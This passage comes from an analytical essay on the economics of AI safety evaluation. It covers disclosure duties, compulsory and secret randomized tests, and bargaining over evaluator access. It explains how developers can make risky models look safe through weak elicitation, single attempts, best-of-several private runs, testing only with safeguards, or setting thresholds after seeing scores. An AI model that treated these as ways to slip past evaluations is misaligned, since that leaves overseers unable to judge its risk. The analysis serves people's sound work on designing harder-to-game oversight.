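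A fall in testing would be harder to detect than a fall in sharing, because a test that nobody runs leaves no record. Spending in the drug industry gives a rough indication of what to expect. Polinsky and Shavell's working paper cites estimates that biopharmaceutical companies spent $51.3 billion on research and development in 2005, most of it on testing products. The top twenty drug manufacturers spent about $800 million in 2003 on monitoring the safety of drugs already on the market. Companies need trial results to get a drug approved, while later monitoring mostly turns up bad news. The difference in spending fits the theory, but the two figures cover different years and different sets of companies. Trials also show whether a drug works, so companies would spend heavily on them anyway.

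A duty to disclose deters testing only if the government can enforce it. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state has some chance of discovering whether a company has a result, because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. If a developer could hide a bad result without being caught, it would keep testing and the public would learn no more than before. AI developers run many informal tests, and a few of an engineer's prompts could reveal a serious danger. A law that covered only formal evaluations would encourage developers to test informally first, and to commission a formal test only when they expected to pass.

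### Making tests compulsory

The most direct remedy is to require the test as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell say that mandatory disclosure would be best if the government could perfectly regulate how much companies test, because the duty to disclose could then no longer discourage testing. Real rules fall far short of that, as their examples show. American regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not how toxic the smoke is.

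A required AI test would have similar gaps. A rule that made developers check whether a model can help with known biological weapons would give them no reason to look for a danger that nobody had listed. A developer that has to test but hopes to find nothing could also meet the requirement with weak elicitation. Required tests are therefore most useful when they cover known dangers and specify a method and a minimum level of effort.

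Compulsory testing can also improve products. Golding gives an example in which companies could raise average quality by 0.25 at a cost of about 0.016, but don't, because customers can't see the improvement. A test costs about 0.20 and gives a clear result three times out of four. Once every company has to test, improving quality becomes profitable, and society gains about 0.03 after all costs. If the test cost 0.25, society would lose about 0.016. The benefit comes almost entirely from the better products, so a required test that never leads anyone to change a model is probably a waste.

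Governments and large customers could achieve much of the same effect by treating untested models as unsafe. If they give an untested model a score of u, testing is worth 0.5 − u under a duty to disclose, so they have to set u below 0.3 to make developers run a test that costs 0.2. Customers won't set u that low on their own if they think an untested model is probably average, but a government can refuse to buy untested models.

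### Tests that others pay for or run

In the score model with a duty to disclose, subsidizing only part of the cost of testing achieves nothing, because testing gains a developer nothing on average. The government would have to pay the full cost, and perhaps more, because the developer also risks a delayed release. If it pays but lets developers hide the results, they will test more, but the public will still hear mostly good news. The government should therefore require publication as a condition of the subsidy. Developers with safe models would have the most reason to accept, and outsiders could draw conclusions about any that refused.

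A developer can't prevent a result by choosing not to test its model if outside evaluators can test it without the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks each of METR's model evaluations as a partnership or as having "No company involvement". The evaluations without company involvement are of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. The evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are partnerships.

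Outside testing works best for models that anyone can run. If a developer runs a model only internally, outsiders need its cooperation to test the model, so the developer can again avoid bad news by refusing. When METR reviewed four companies' internal models, it let them choose to withdraw without any public mention.

### Keeping self-audits out of court

A legal privilege for self-audits stops a company's opponents from using the results against it. In the 1990s several American states created such privileges for audits of compliance with environmental law. A privilege protects a company more than a reduced penalty for reporting a violation does, because it can also cover problems that the company never reports.

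The repair example shows why a privilege might help. Under a duty to disclose, a test was worth 0.1 because half of developers found a fault and gained 0.2 by repairing it. Now suppose that a document recording the fault also costs the developer 0.25 in lawsuits. A developer that finds a fault is then 0.05 worse off even after repairing it. Even a free test would lose the developer 0.025 on average, so it won't test. If a privilege stops courts from admitting the document as evidence, the test is worth 0.1 again.

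The effects of a legal privilege for test results depend on what it covers. If it only bars the use of results in court and the results stay public, customers and regulators still learn about the danger, but victims lose evidence they may need to win a case. If it also lets the developer keep the results secret, it undoes the duty to disclose, and developers with the worst scores can again do better by hiding a fault than by repairing it. A privilege that applies only if the company promptly repairs what it found would remove most of the temptation to hide faults, but someone outside the company would have to see enough to confirm the repair.

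It is also hard to judge a privilege by the number of audits, because companies might audit more without repairing more, or might relabel ordinary business records as audits to keep them from plaintiffs. For an environmental privilege, the better measure is whether pollution falls. AI has no equivalent measure for rare disasters, so a legislature that created a privilege for AI evaluations might not find out for years whether the privilege had made models safer.

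AI developers already have a private arrangement with some of the same effects. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which recipients may use only for listed safety purposes. By the Forum's own assessment, this led to concrete safety improvements in its first year. Under such an agreement, a developer can warn its competitors about a danger without telling its customers. The developer therefore has more reason to look for problems that other companies can help fix, but the agreement doesn't help customers decide whether to trust the model.

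## How the choice of tests shapes the results

A developer that has to publish its test results still chooses which version of the model to test, which tools to give it, how many attempts it gets and what score counts as dangerous. These choices can make a risky model look safe even if every sentence in the report is true.

### Weak elicitation and single attempts

The simplest way to get a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is to put little effort into elicitation. Stein-Perlman found signs of this in company reports, which he reviewed in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). For example, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in the company's own test on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's tests, so the gap between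 the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but didn't explain the difference.

A Meta model's score on one set of hacking tests rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta's tests couldn't have ruled that out. He calls his examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic review. The examples show that elicitation can change a result enormously, but not how often this happens.

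The number of attempts also affects the results. If a model has probability p of completing a task on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 15% | 15% | 56% | 80% | over 99% |

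Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt. It later counted several attempts and got about 0.72. Neither figure was false. For comparison, eight independent attempts would raise a 15% pass rate to 73%.

A single-attempt average doesn't show how much more attempts would raise a model's score. A model that has a 10% chance at each of ten tasks scores 10% on average, and so does a model that always completes one task and never the other nine. If each model gets ten attempts per task and needs only one success, the first model's average rises to about 65% and the second's stays at 10%.

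Whether the success rate over one attempt or over several is more useful depends on the danger. A hacker can run attack code to see if it works, and ask for another version if it doesn't. Someone trying to make a pathogen can't easily tell which of ten sets of instructions is correct, so the single-attempt figure may be closer to the real risk. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving models one attempt at AI research tasks.

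Companies could easily publish both figures. They already make the distinction when they compare products. For example, Google noted in its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card that the higher of two scores for a competitor's model came from a majority vote over 64 answers.

### The best of several private runs

A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Suppose ten versions would each comply with 10% of dangerous requests in the long run, and the developer tests each one on a different random set of 100 requests. The lowest of the ten results will be about 5.7% on average. If the developer releases that version and publishes that result, it reports the test accurately but makes the model look almost twice as safe as it is.

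This effect grows with the number of runs and with how noisy the test is. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations better than a typical run, the best of ten is 1.54 better, and the best of 27 is 2.0 better.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The scores measure what people like rather than what is safe, but developers could choose which results to share, as they can with safety evaluations. They could test many versions privately and publish one score.

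To see how much luck could affect a model's score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the test with identical copies is fair regardless of who submits them.

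Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the two copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but this random variation is also why picking the best of several scores inflates the result. Arena estimated that 50 private tests would add only about 11 points to a score based on 3,000 votes, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation in their simulation arbitrarily. The simulation is the weakest part of the paper. In one place the paper puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another at about 50 points from 20 versions. If the identical copies' margins of about 20 points either way are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high, which is closer to Arena's estimate than to 100.

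New votes gradually correct an inflated Arena score. A published safety result usually gets no such correction, because nobody runs the test again.

Meta's entry also differed from the model it released. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. A safety report can mislead in the same way if the developer tests a cautious version and releases a more compliant one.

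The rules have since become stricter. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 treats a score from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. Under the April 2026 rules, Arena won't stop testing a public model once it has started. A developer that wants an early listing for an unreleased model must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Developers can still test several unreleased versions and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

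### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model without its safeguards, which shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its refusals. It can also test the model with safeguards, which shows how often the released product helps with dangerous requests. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report both.

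They tested four models that were current at the time. To estimate what the models could do without safeguards, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that are harmless enough for models to answer. To test the safeguards, they used 39 openly dangerous chemistry questions. The approximate results were:

| Model | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
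|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

These results show how one accurate number can hide an important difference between models. Someone who saw only the first column couldn't tell GPT-4o from o1, although GPT-4o complied with more than three times as many dangerous requests. o1 and Gemini look alike in the second column, but o1 would be much more useful to a person who got past its safeguards. The test had only 39 questions, so 10–15% is just four to six of them, and companies have long since replaced all four models.

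Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but hadn't said how often it refused, and had published no results with safeguards. Google had published results only with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, but it let customers retrain the model on any data, which could remove its refusals. Meta summarized its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks in one sentence that didn't make clear which version it had tested. In Meta's hacking tests, a model it described as having no guardrails still refused some requests, so its score may have been too low.

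Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal tests are useful even when a model can't do anything dangerous, because they also show whether the safeguards will be ready for the next, more capable model. For a single release decision, a developer can reasonably rely on capability tests alone. But a developer that is free to choose between capability and refusal results will publish whichever is more flattering.

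A more practical objection is that a version without safeguards is dangerous to create and keep. Bowen and colleagues propose restricting access to it and letting developers give the details to government institutes, which would publish summaries. The second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers also called for comparing a model's risks with and without safeguards.

### Thresholds that nobody can check

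A score is hard to interpret if the developer doesn't say what score would have worried it. Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain why these results fell short of that or what result would have changed its mind. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, yet the company said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at them.

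Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated computer networks, but gave no scores. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three. In its Sonnet 3.7 report, Anthropic had also warned that one biology test had become too easy to rule out danger. In its Claude 4 report, it said its models were below the threshold on that test and left out the warning.

All these conclusions may have been right, and the companies may have had better evidence than they published. But if a developer can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the score, it can avoid having to act on any result.

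Google's reporting has improved in at least one respect. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report (Fortune, 2025). That November it published a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A separate report makes the results easier to find, but readers still need to know which results would have stopped the release.

### Secret tests chosen at random

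An evaluator can make a test harder to game by hiding what it will contain. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game in which an evaluator wants a developer to improve its model at everything that matters to society, but has tests for only part of it. The developer also knows about other tasks. It sees the rules, then builds the model it expects to score highest.

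Suppose four risks matter equally: biological weapons, hacking, fraud and loss of control. The developer divides its safety effort among them, and its safety score on each is the square root of the share of effort it spends there. The evaluator has tests only for biological weapons and hacking.

If the evaluator announces those two tests, the developer spends half its effort on each and scores 0.71 on both. It does nothing about fraud or loss of control, so its average across all four subjects is 0.35. If the evaluator instead says only that it will draw one test at random from a secret collection, a developer that thinks all four subjects are equally likely spends a quarter of its effort on each and scores 0.5 on everything. The published score falls from 0.71 to 0.5, but the average across all four subjects rises from 0.35 to 0.5.

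The developer works on fraud because it doesn't know that the evaluator has no fraud test. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, announced set of tests can guarantee the best outcome when the evaluator doesn't know everything that matters. With one secret test chosen at random, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most 4BD. B is the largest difference in score that any two models can have on one task. D measures the mismatch between the developer's beliefs about the test and what matters to society, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap).

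If the developer's beliefs about what will be tested match what society cares about, D is 0 and nothing is lost. If the developer has worked out that only biological weapons and hacking will be tested, D is 0.5 and the limit on the loss is 2, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the developer's beliefs are close to what society cares about.

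Drawing tasks at random makes the score noisy. If the evaluator draws k tasks from a large collection, the variance of the score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across tasks. Suppose two models have true averages of 0.6 and 0.7, σ is 0.3 for both, and each model gets its own random tasks. The worse model then outscores the better one about 41% of the time with one task each, 23% with ten and 1% with 100.

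Using more tasks per round reduces the noise but reveals the secret sooner. After t rounds of k tasks each, the developer has seen m = kt tasks, and the limit on the loss grows in proportion to m/(m + N), where N is the number of tasks that matter. If N = 400, that fraction is 9% after ten rounds of four tasks and 50% after ten rounds of 40. In the example, a developer that never sees a fraud test eventually stops working on fraud.

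The evaluator can counter this by adding tests for neglected dangers, which it can find by reading incident reports and reviewing what its tests cover. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks adapted from a public exam for AI models. The loss kept growing when the evaluator never corrected its coverage, but peaked and then fell when it did.

They also derive how many tasks to use. When corrections are fast, the best number is roughly σ√(ρN), where ρ is the share of the test mix that the evaluator replaces each round. With N = 10,000 tasks, a tenth replaced each round and σ = 0.3, the best number is about ten. But with ten tasks, the wrong model came out ahead 23% of the time in the earlier example, which is too often for a decision about a dangerous release. The formula gives noise and narrow training equal weight, and a safety evaluator would probably want more tasks and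 faster replacement. In practice, though, replacement is slow. HELM, a collection of tests run by Stanford researchers, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

Noise also makes hidden retries more valuable. A developer that could take the ten-task test ten times and publish only its best result would score about 0.15 higher. Random tests therefore work badly if developers can withdraw their results.

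Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to check. In a companion paper, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, an American college admissions exam, works this way. AI tests are harder to keep private than the SAT because the evaluator usually has to send every question to the developer's servers, unless it uses technical means to hide the questions.

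Keeping tests secret doesn't always make scores more informative. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of developers, customers, regulators and funders. Keeping test items and their weights private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. The researchers present this as a hypothesis to investigate, since they chose many of the market's rules themselves.

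### Plans, registers and stated assumptions

Secret questions make it harder to prepare for a test, but they don't stop anyone from choosing among the results. To prevent that, the evaluator and developer can agree on a plan before testing starts. The plan should fix the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the score that would count as dangerous. With such a plan, Anthropic could still have decided that a biology test had become too easy, but it would have had to explain why it went back to using the test.

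A register of every run, including abandoned ones, lets readers correct for selection. In the example with ten versions, a reader who sees a compliance rate of 6% and knows it was the lowest of ten can work out that the true rate is probably closer to 10%. If the register includes the other nine results, the reader can average all ten.

Developers may respond to a register as they may to a duty to disclose, by testing informally before registering a test or by testing less. Registration therefore works best when a government or large customer requires the tests and an outside evaluator supplies questions that the developer hasn't seen.

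Fixed plans can also hinder good testing. If a model does something unexpected, the evaluator should investigate it even if the plan doesn't cover it. The report can include these findings as long as it separates them from the results of the planned tests.

Even a complete register can't show whether the tests were the right ones. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers state and defend the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that outside experts review the arguments. For a test of an existing model, the assumptions include that the testers considered every important way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous ones, and that the testers brought out the model's full abilities.

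Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify some of these assumptions for AI systems that act on their own. They propose that regulators halt development when the justification is inadequate. Developers would have a strong reason to oppose such a drastic rule. Even without it, publishing the assumptions would help critics dispute specific claims, such as that 20 hours of elicitation was enough.

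Few reports provide this information. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside evaluators from 0 to 2 on how fully they described different aspects of the evaluation. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, but only 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. These scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report could get full marks on review by stating that nobody had reviewed it.

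### What evaluators choose to highlight

Evaluators can be selective too. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that the media reward dramatic findings about what a model can do, with little regard for how often the model does it: "the headline is almost as good with 1% as with 50%". He adds that developers sometimes welcome frightening results, because a model that can scheme or hack also sounds impressive. Developers can encourage such findings by choosing what access to give evaluators and which results to feature in their own reports.

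An evaluator can get a striking result without fabricating anything, by running many tests. Suppose a harmless model has a 5% chance of producing something that looks alarming in any given scenario. An evaluator that tries 20 independent scenarios has a 64% chance of finding at least one such result. If it publishes that scenario and leaves out the other 19, readers will think the model is more dangerous than it is.

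Funding can add to the pressure. Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for more evaluations. This doesn't show that any given finding is exaggerated. Most evaluators also need developers to grant them access again, which pushes them toward less alarming findings, but a reader can't assume the two pressures cancel out. Evaluators should therefore register their own scenarios as well, and report how many they tried and how often the alarming behavior occurred.

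## Why bargaining over access can fail

Outside evaluators need the developer's permission for many evaluations, because only the developer can provide the unreleased model, the version without safeguards or the records of internal tests. The evaluator and developer must therefore agree on terms, and they can fail to agree even when a deal would benefit both and neither makes a mistake.

### Access as something to trade

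Suppose an evaluator wants to test a model and publish what it finds. Let c be the developer's cost of allowing this, including staff time, a delayed release and the risk that secrets leak. Let v be the value of the results to the evaluator or its funder, such as an insurer. Access is efficient when v is greater than c. If c is $2 million and v is $3 million, both sides gain at any price in between.

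Only the developer knows what access would cost it (c), because only it knows what a tester would see and how much that would help a competitor. Only the funder knows how much the results are worth to it (v). The developer may therefore claim that access would cost it $2.8 million, hoping for a higher price, while the funder claims that the results are worth only $2.2 million. If both stick to their claims, they lose a deal that would have created $1 million of value.

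The argument also holds when developers pay evaluators, as they often do. A developer that expects a good report to win it contracts can subtract that benefit from c. If the result is negative, the developer will pay for the evaluation. The hard cases are developers that expect to lose from access, because they have valuable secrets or expect bad findings.

A nonprofit that can't offer money may offer concessions instead, such as a narrower test or a less detailed report. These concessions reduce what the developer loses by granting access (c), but they also reduce the value of the evaluation (v), so they are a wasteful substitute for money.

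### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee an efficient result under these conditions:

- Each side knows its own value but not the other's, and the two values are independent, so knowing one gives no clue to the other.
- c can fall anywhere in one range and v anywhere in another, and the ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile.
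- Both sides care only about their average gain, measured in money.
- Either side can walk away, and it will if it expects to lose. This is the participation constraint.
- No outsider adds money.

The theorem covers haggling, auctions, arbitration and any other procedure the two sides might try. Economists prove results this general with the revelation principle. For any procedure in which both sides bluff as well as they can, a mediator could ask each side for its true value in confidence, work out how it would have bluffed, and impose the same outcome. Neither side would gain by lying to the mediator, because a lie would only replace its best bluff with a different one. So if no truthful scheme is efficient, no procedure with bluffing is efficient either.

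### Why truthful reporting costs too much

In the simplest case, c and v are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An efficient scheme grants access whenever v exceeds c, which happens half the time. In those cases v exceeds c by an average of 1/3, so the average gain across all negotiations is 1/6.

A developer with a cost of 0.4 can claim a cost of 0.5. It then gets a deal whenever v is above 0.5, which is half the time, on the same terms as a developer whose cost really is 0.5. Each deal costs it 0.1 less, so on average it ends up 0.05 better off than that developer. To give it no reason to lie, the scheme has to leave it at least that much better off when it tells the truth, and this gain is called its information rent.

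A developer with a cost of 0.5 could likewise claim 0.6, and so on up to the highest cost of 1. Adding up many such small steps gives a developer with cost c a rent of at least (1 − c)²/2, which is 0.18 when c is 0.4 and averages 1/6 over all developers. By the same reasoning, a funder with value v needs a rent of at least v²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two rents add up to 1/3, but the deals create only 1/6, so someone outside the deal has to supply the other 1/6.

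Suppose a mediator pays the developer v, the funder's reported value for access, and charges the funder c, the developer's reported cost, whenever v exceeds c. Neither side's report affects its own price, as in the sealed-bid piano sale, so both report truthfully. If c is 0.3 and v is 0.7, the developer receives 0.7 and the funder pays 0.3. Each gains 0.4, the whole value of the deal, and the mediator loses 0.4.

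For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest subsidy is the integral of P(c < t) × P(v > t) over prices t from the lowest possible v to the highest possible c. In the uniform case, this is the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. If the ranges don't overlap, the subsidy is zero. For example, if c is never above 0.5 and v is never below 0.6, both sides would always accept a fixed price of 0.55.

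The theorem applies only when both sides have private information. If everyone knew that v was 0.8, the funder could offer the developer 0.8, and the developer would accept whenever its cost was lower. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) studies payments of this kind for data when the owners' costs of sharing are private but the buyers' benefits are known. It shows that owners report their true costs under such a rule, but not if each is paid according to how much its data improved the buyer's model.

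The theorem also requires values that are spread over a range. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe an exception that fits access well. Suppose c is either $1 million or $4 million, and v is either zero or $3 million. A fixed price of $2 million then produces a deal only when c is $1 million and v is $3 million, which is the only case where a deal is worthwhile. Adding a small chance of every value in between makes full efficiency impossible, but the same price would still capture nearly all the gains.

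Real negotiators are less calculating than the theorem assumes, but this probably doesn't make bargaining efficient. Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, shows that the impossibility also holds under many theories in which people wrongly predict how others will behave. The exceptions include theories in which people don't notice that they could gain by acting as if they had a different value. Wolitzky (2016) works out when efficient trade is possible between people who plan for the worst and know little more than each other's average value.

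### The best deal without a subsidy

Without outside money, the best scheme in the uniform case grants access only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Here is how it compares with other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Access occurs when | Share of cases | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with a subsidy of 1/6 | v is above c | 1/2 (50%) | 1/6 (0.167) |
| Best without a subsidy | v − c is at least 1/4 | 9/32 (28%) | 9/64 (0.141) |
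| Fixed price of 0.5 | v is above 0.5 and c is below it | 1/4 (25%) | 1/8 (0.125) |
| Broker seeking profit | v − c is at least 1/2 | 1/8 (12.5%) | 1/12 (0.083) |

The best unsubsidized scheme loses 44% of the worthwhile deals. But these are the least valuable ones, so the surplus falls by only 16%. So in this example, the theorem alone doesn't explain why an evaluation that is very valuable to the funder wouldn't happen.

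Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already found a simple game that achieves this result. Both sides name a price at the same time. If the funder's offer is at least as high as the developer's demand, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium Chatterjee and Samuelson found, the developer demands 2c/3 + 1/4 and the funder offers 2v/3 + 1/12. With c at 0.3 and v at 0.7, the demand is 0.45 and the offer is 0.55, so they trade at 0.5. With c at 0.4 and v at 0.6, the demand is 0.52 and the offer is 0.48, so they don't trade.

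This game can also have a much worse outcome, in which no deal ever happens. If developers always demand 1 and funders always offer 0, neither side can gain by changing only its own behavior. A fixed price avoids this risk and gives up little. It also removes any reason to bluff, because each side can only accept or refuse.

The broker in the table arranges deals for its own profit. In the uniform case, it pays the developer v − 1/2 and charges the funder c + 1/2. If c is 0.2 and v is 0.9, the developer gets 0.4, the funder pays 0.7 and the broker keeps 0.3. On average, the broker's deals produce half of the possible surplus, and the broker keeps half of that. A company that controlled the market for AI model access would have a similar incentive to arrange too few evaluations.

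Outsiders cannot easily tell whether bargaining has failed, because a developer's refusal could mean that access wasn't worthwhile. Even under the best unsubsidized scheme, 72% of negotiations end without a deal, and access would have been worthwhile in only about 30% of those.

Bargaining is easier when both sides know that a deal is worthwhile. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) analyzes this situation when each side's only secret is how well it would do without a deal. Suppose a deal creates a total value of 1 to share, and each side would get between 0 and 0.4 without one. An equal split always leaves both sides better off than no deal. But if the terms gave more to a developer that would do better without a deal, every developer would claim that it would do well without one.

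If the two sides can pay each other and every combination of outside options is possible, an efficient scheme provably can't give either side more, on average, for having a better outside option. This supports using standard terms whenever everyone agrees that some evaluation should happen.

### When bad findings make access costlier

The theorem assumes that the harm to the developer from sharing a result (c) is independent of the result's value to outsiders (v). With safety evaluations, the two probably rise together, because an alarming finding hurts the developer more than an unremarkable one and is more useful to outsiders.

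Suppose the severity of what an evaluator would find is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only the developer knows it. Giving access costs the developer an amount equal to the severity, and the results are worth 1.5 times that to the funder, so a deal could always benefit both. But if the funder offers 0.6, only developers with a severity below 0.6 accept. Their average severity is 0.3, so the funder pays 0.6 for results worth 0.45 on average. It also loses money at any other price above zero, so it offers nothing and no deal happens.

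This is adverse selection, which George Akerlof described in 1970 for used cars. It is worse than the bargaining problem in the theorem because it can prevent every deal, not just the least valuable ones. In this example, deals are still possible if access is worth more than twice what the developer loses by granting it. If the results are worth three times the severity, the funder can offer 1, every developer accepts, and the funder gets results worth 1.5 on average.

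Adverse selection also distorts what the public learns. A charity willing to lose money might offer 0.4, and would test only models with a severity below 0.4. Those models have an average severity of 0.2, while the average for all models is 0.5. Someone who read only these reports would think AI models were much safer than they are.

Outsiders could correct for this by assuming the worst about developers that refuse access, which would also give developers more reason to grant it. But the laboratory experiments on disclosure found that people tend not to be suspicious enough when information is withheld.

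### When the benefits go to the public

An evaluator's findings can protect people who had no part in the deal. Suppose access costs a developer 0.5, and ten insurers would each gain 0.1 from a published report. The report is worth 1 to them in total, but no insurer will pay more than 0.1 for it. They could pool their money, but each would have reason to understate how much it values the report so that the others pay more. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin had found a closely related impossibility result for goods that everyone shares.

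An insurer could pay for a private report instead, but then the other nine would learn nothing. Arrow (1962) explains the conflict in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Copying information costs almost nothing, so the best use of existing information is to give it to everyone for free. But if it is free, nobody has a commercial reason to produce it.

Repeated dealings can help parties cooperate. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) models companies that share security information as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by withholding information, no matter what the others do. Patient companies can still keep sharing if they interact repeatedly and tell each other what they have observed, even when each sees the others' behavior imperfectly. A group of insurers could similarly exclude a member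 that never paid its share. The future victims of an epidemic can't form such a group because nobody knows who they will be.

A government agency could bargain for the public, but those talks could also fail. *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck, 2015) extends the impossibility result to cases where one party's choice affects another but not the reverse, such as a steel mill whose pollution harms a laundry. A developer that can release its model without an evaluation is like the mill, because its choice affects the public.

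In an example adapted from Abeliuk and colleagues, a developer earns 100 by releasing without an evaluation, or somewhere between 0 and 100 by allowing one. The evaluation is worth 100 to the public, which is at least as much as it could cost the developer. An agency that wants to maximize the public benefit minus its payment will offer 50, and half of developers will refuse. If the evaluation is worth 200 or more, the agency will offer 100 and every developer will accept. Abeliuk and colleagues propose a single offer as a reasonable second best, and show that a random series of offers does no better.

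### Arrow's information paradox

A buyer can inspect a used car without taking it home, but a buyer who inspects information has already acquired it for free. As Arrow wrote, "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information".

An evaluator may want to see a developer's internal test records before deciding whether they are worth a month of its staff's time, but once it has read them, it already has much of what it was negotiating for. Similarly, the developer may want to check that the evaluator's test questions are sensible before it agrees to be judged by them, but after seeing them it could train its model to pass.

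Arrow suggests that buyers in this position may pay based on the average value of similar information in the past. They would then underpay for unusually revealing records and overpay for uninformative ones, so developers would mostly offer uninformative records.

Resale adds to the problem because any buyer can copy information at little or no cost and pass it on, so the original owner can lose control of it after a single sale. Arrow thought legal protection could only partly prevent this, because a piece of information is hard to define precisely and people take what they know with them when they change jobs. A contract may stop an evaluator's employee from copying a file, but not from remembering at her next job which training method worked. Escrow and secure hardware address part of this problem by letting one side check information without keeping it.

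### Ways around the theorem

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, says that any trading scheme must give up at least one of efficiency, a balanced budget, voluntary participation and truthfulness. Giving up truthfulness doesn't help, because by the revelation principle, a game in which both sides bluff can't do better than a truthful scheme. Aldridge's example of giving up truthfulness is bargaining at a posted price, but a posted price gives nobody a reason to lie and still misses some worthwhile deals.

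According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, many economists have found that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. This works for wheat because a buyer can go to another farmer. An evaluator that wants to know whether one company's model is dangerous can't test a competitor's model instead. More evaluators would give developers more choice, but each developer would still control access to its own model.

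#### A subsidy

An outsider can pay the missing 1/6, but this isn't always worthwhile. In the uniform case, a full subsidy raises the average surplus from 0.141 to 0.167, a gain of 0.026, so it is worthwhile only if raising each dollar of tax wastes less than about 16 cents. If each evaluation also brings the public an extra 0.5, the gain rises to 0.135, and the subsidy is worthwhile unless raising a dollar wastes more than about 81 cents.

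The two sides could also collude against whoever pays the subsidy. Under the pricing rule described earlier, a developer with a cost of 0.3 and a funder with a value of 0.7 receive a subsidy of 0.4. If they agree to report a cost of 0 and a value of 1 instead, they receive a subsidy of 1 and can share the extra money. Developers and evaluators that work together for years would have many chances to do this.

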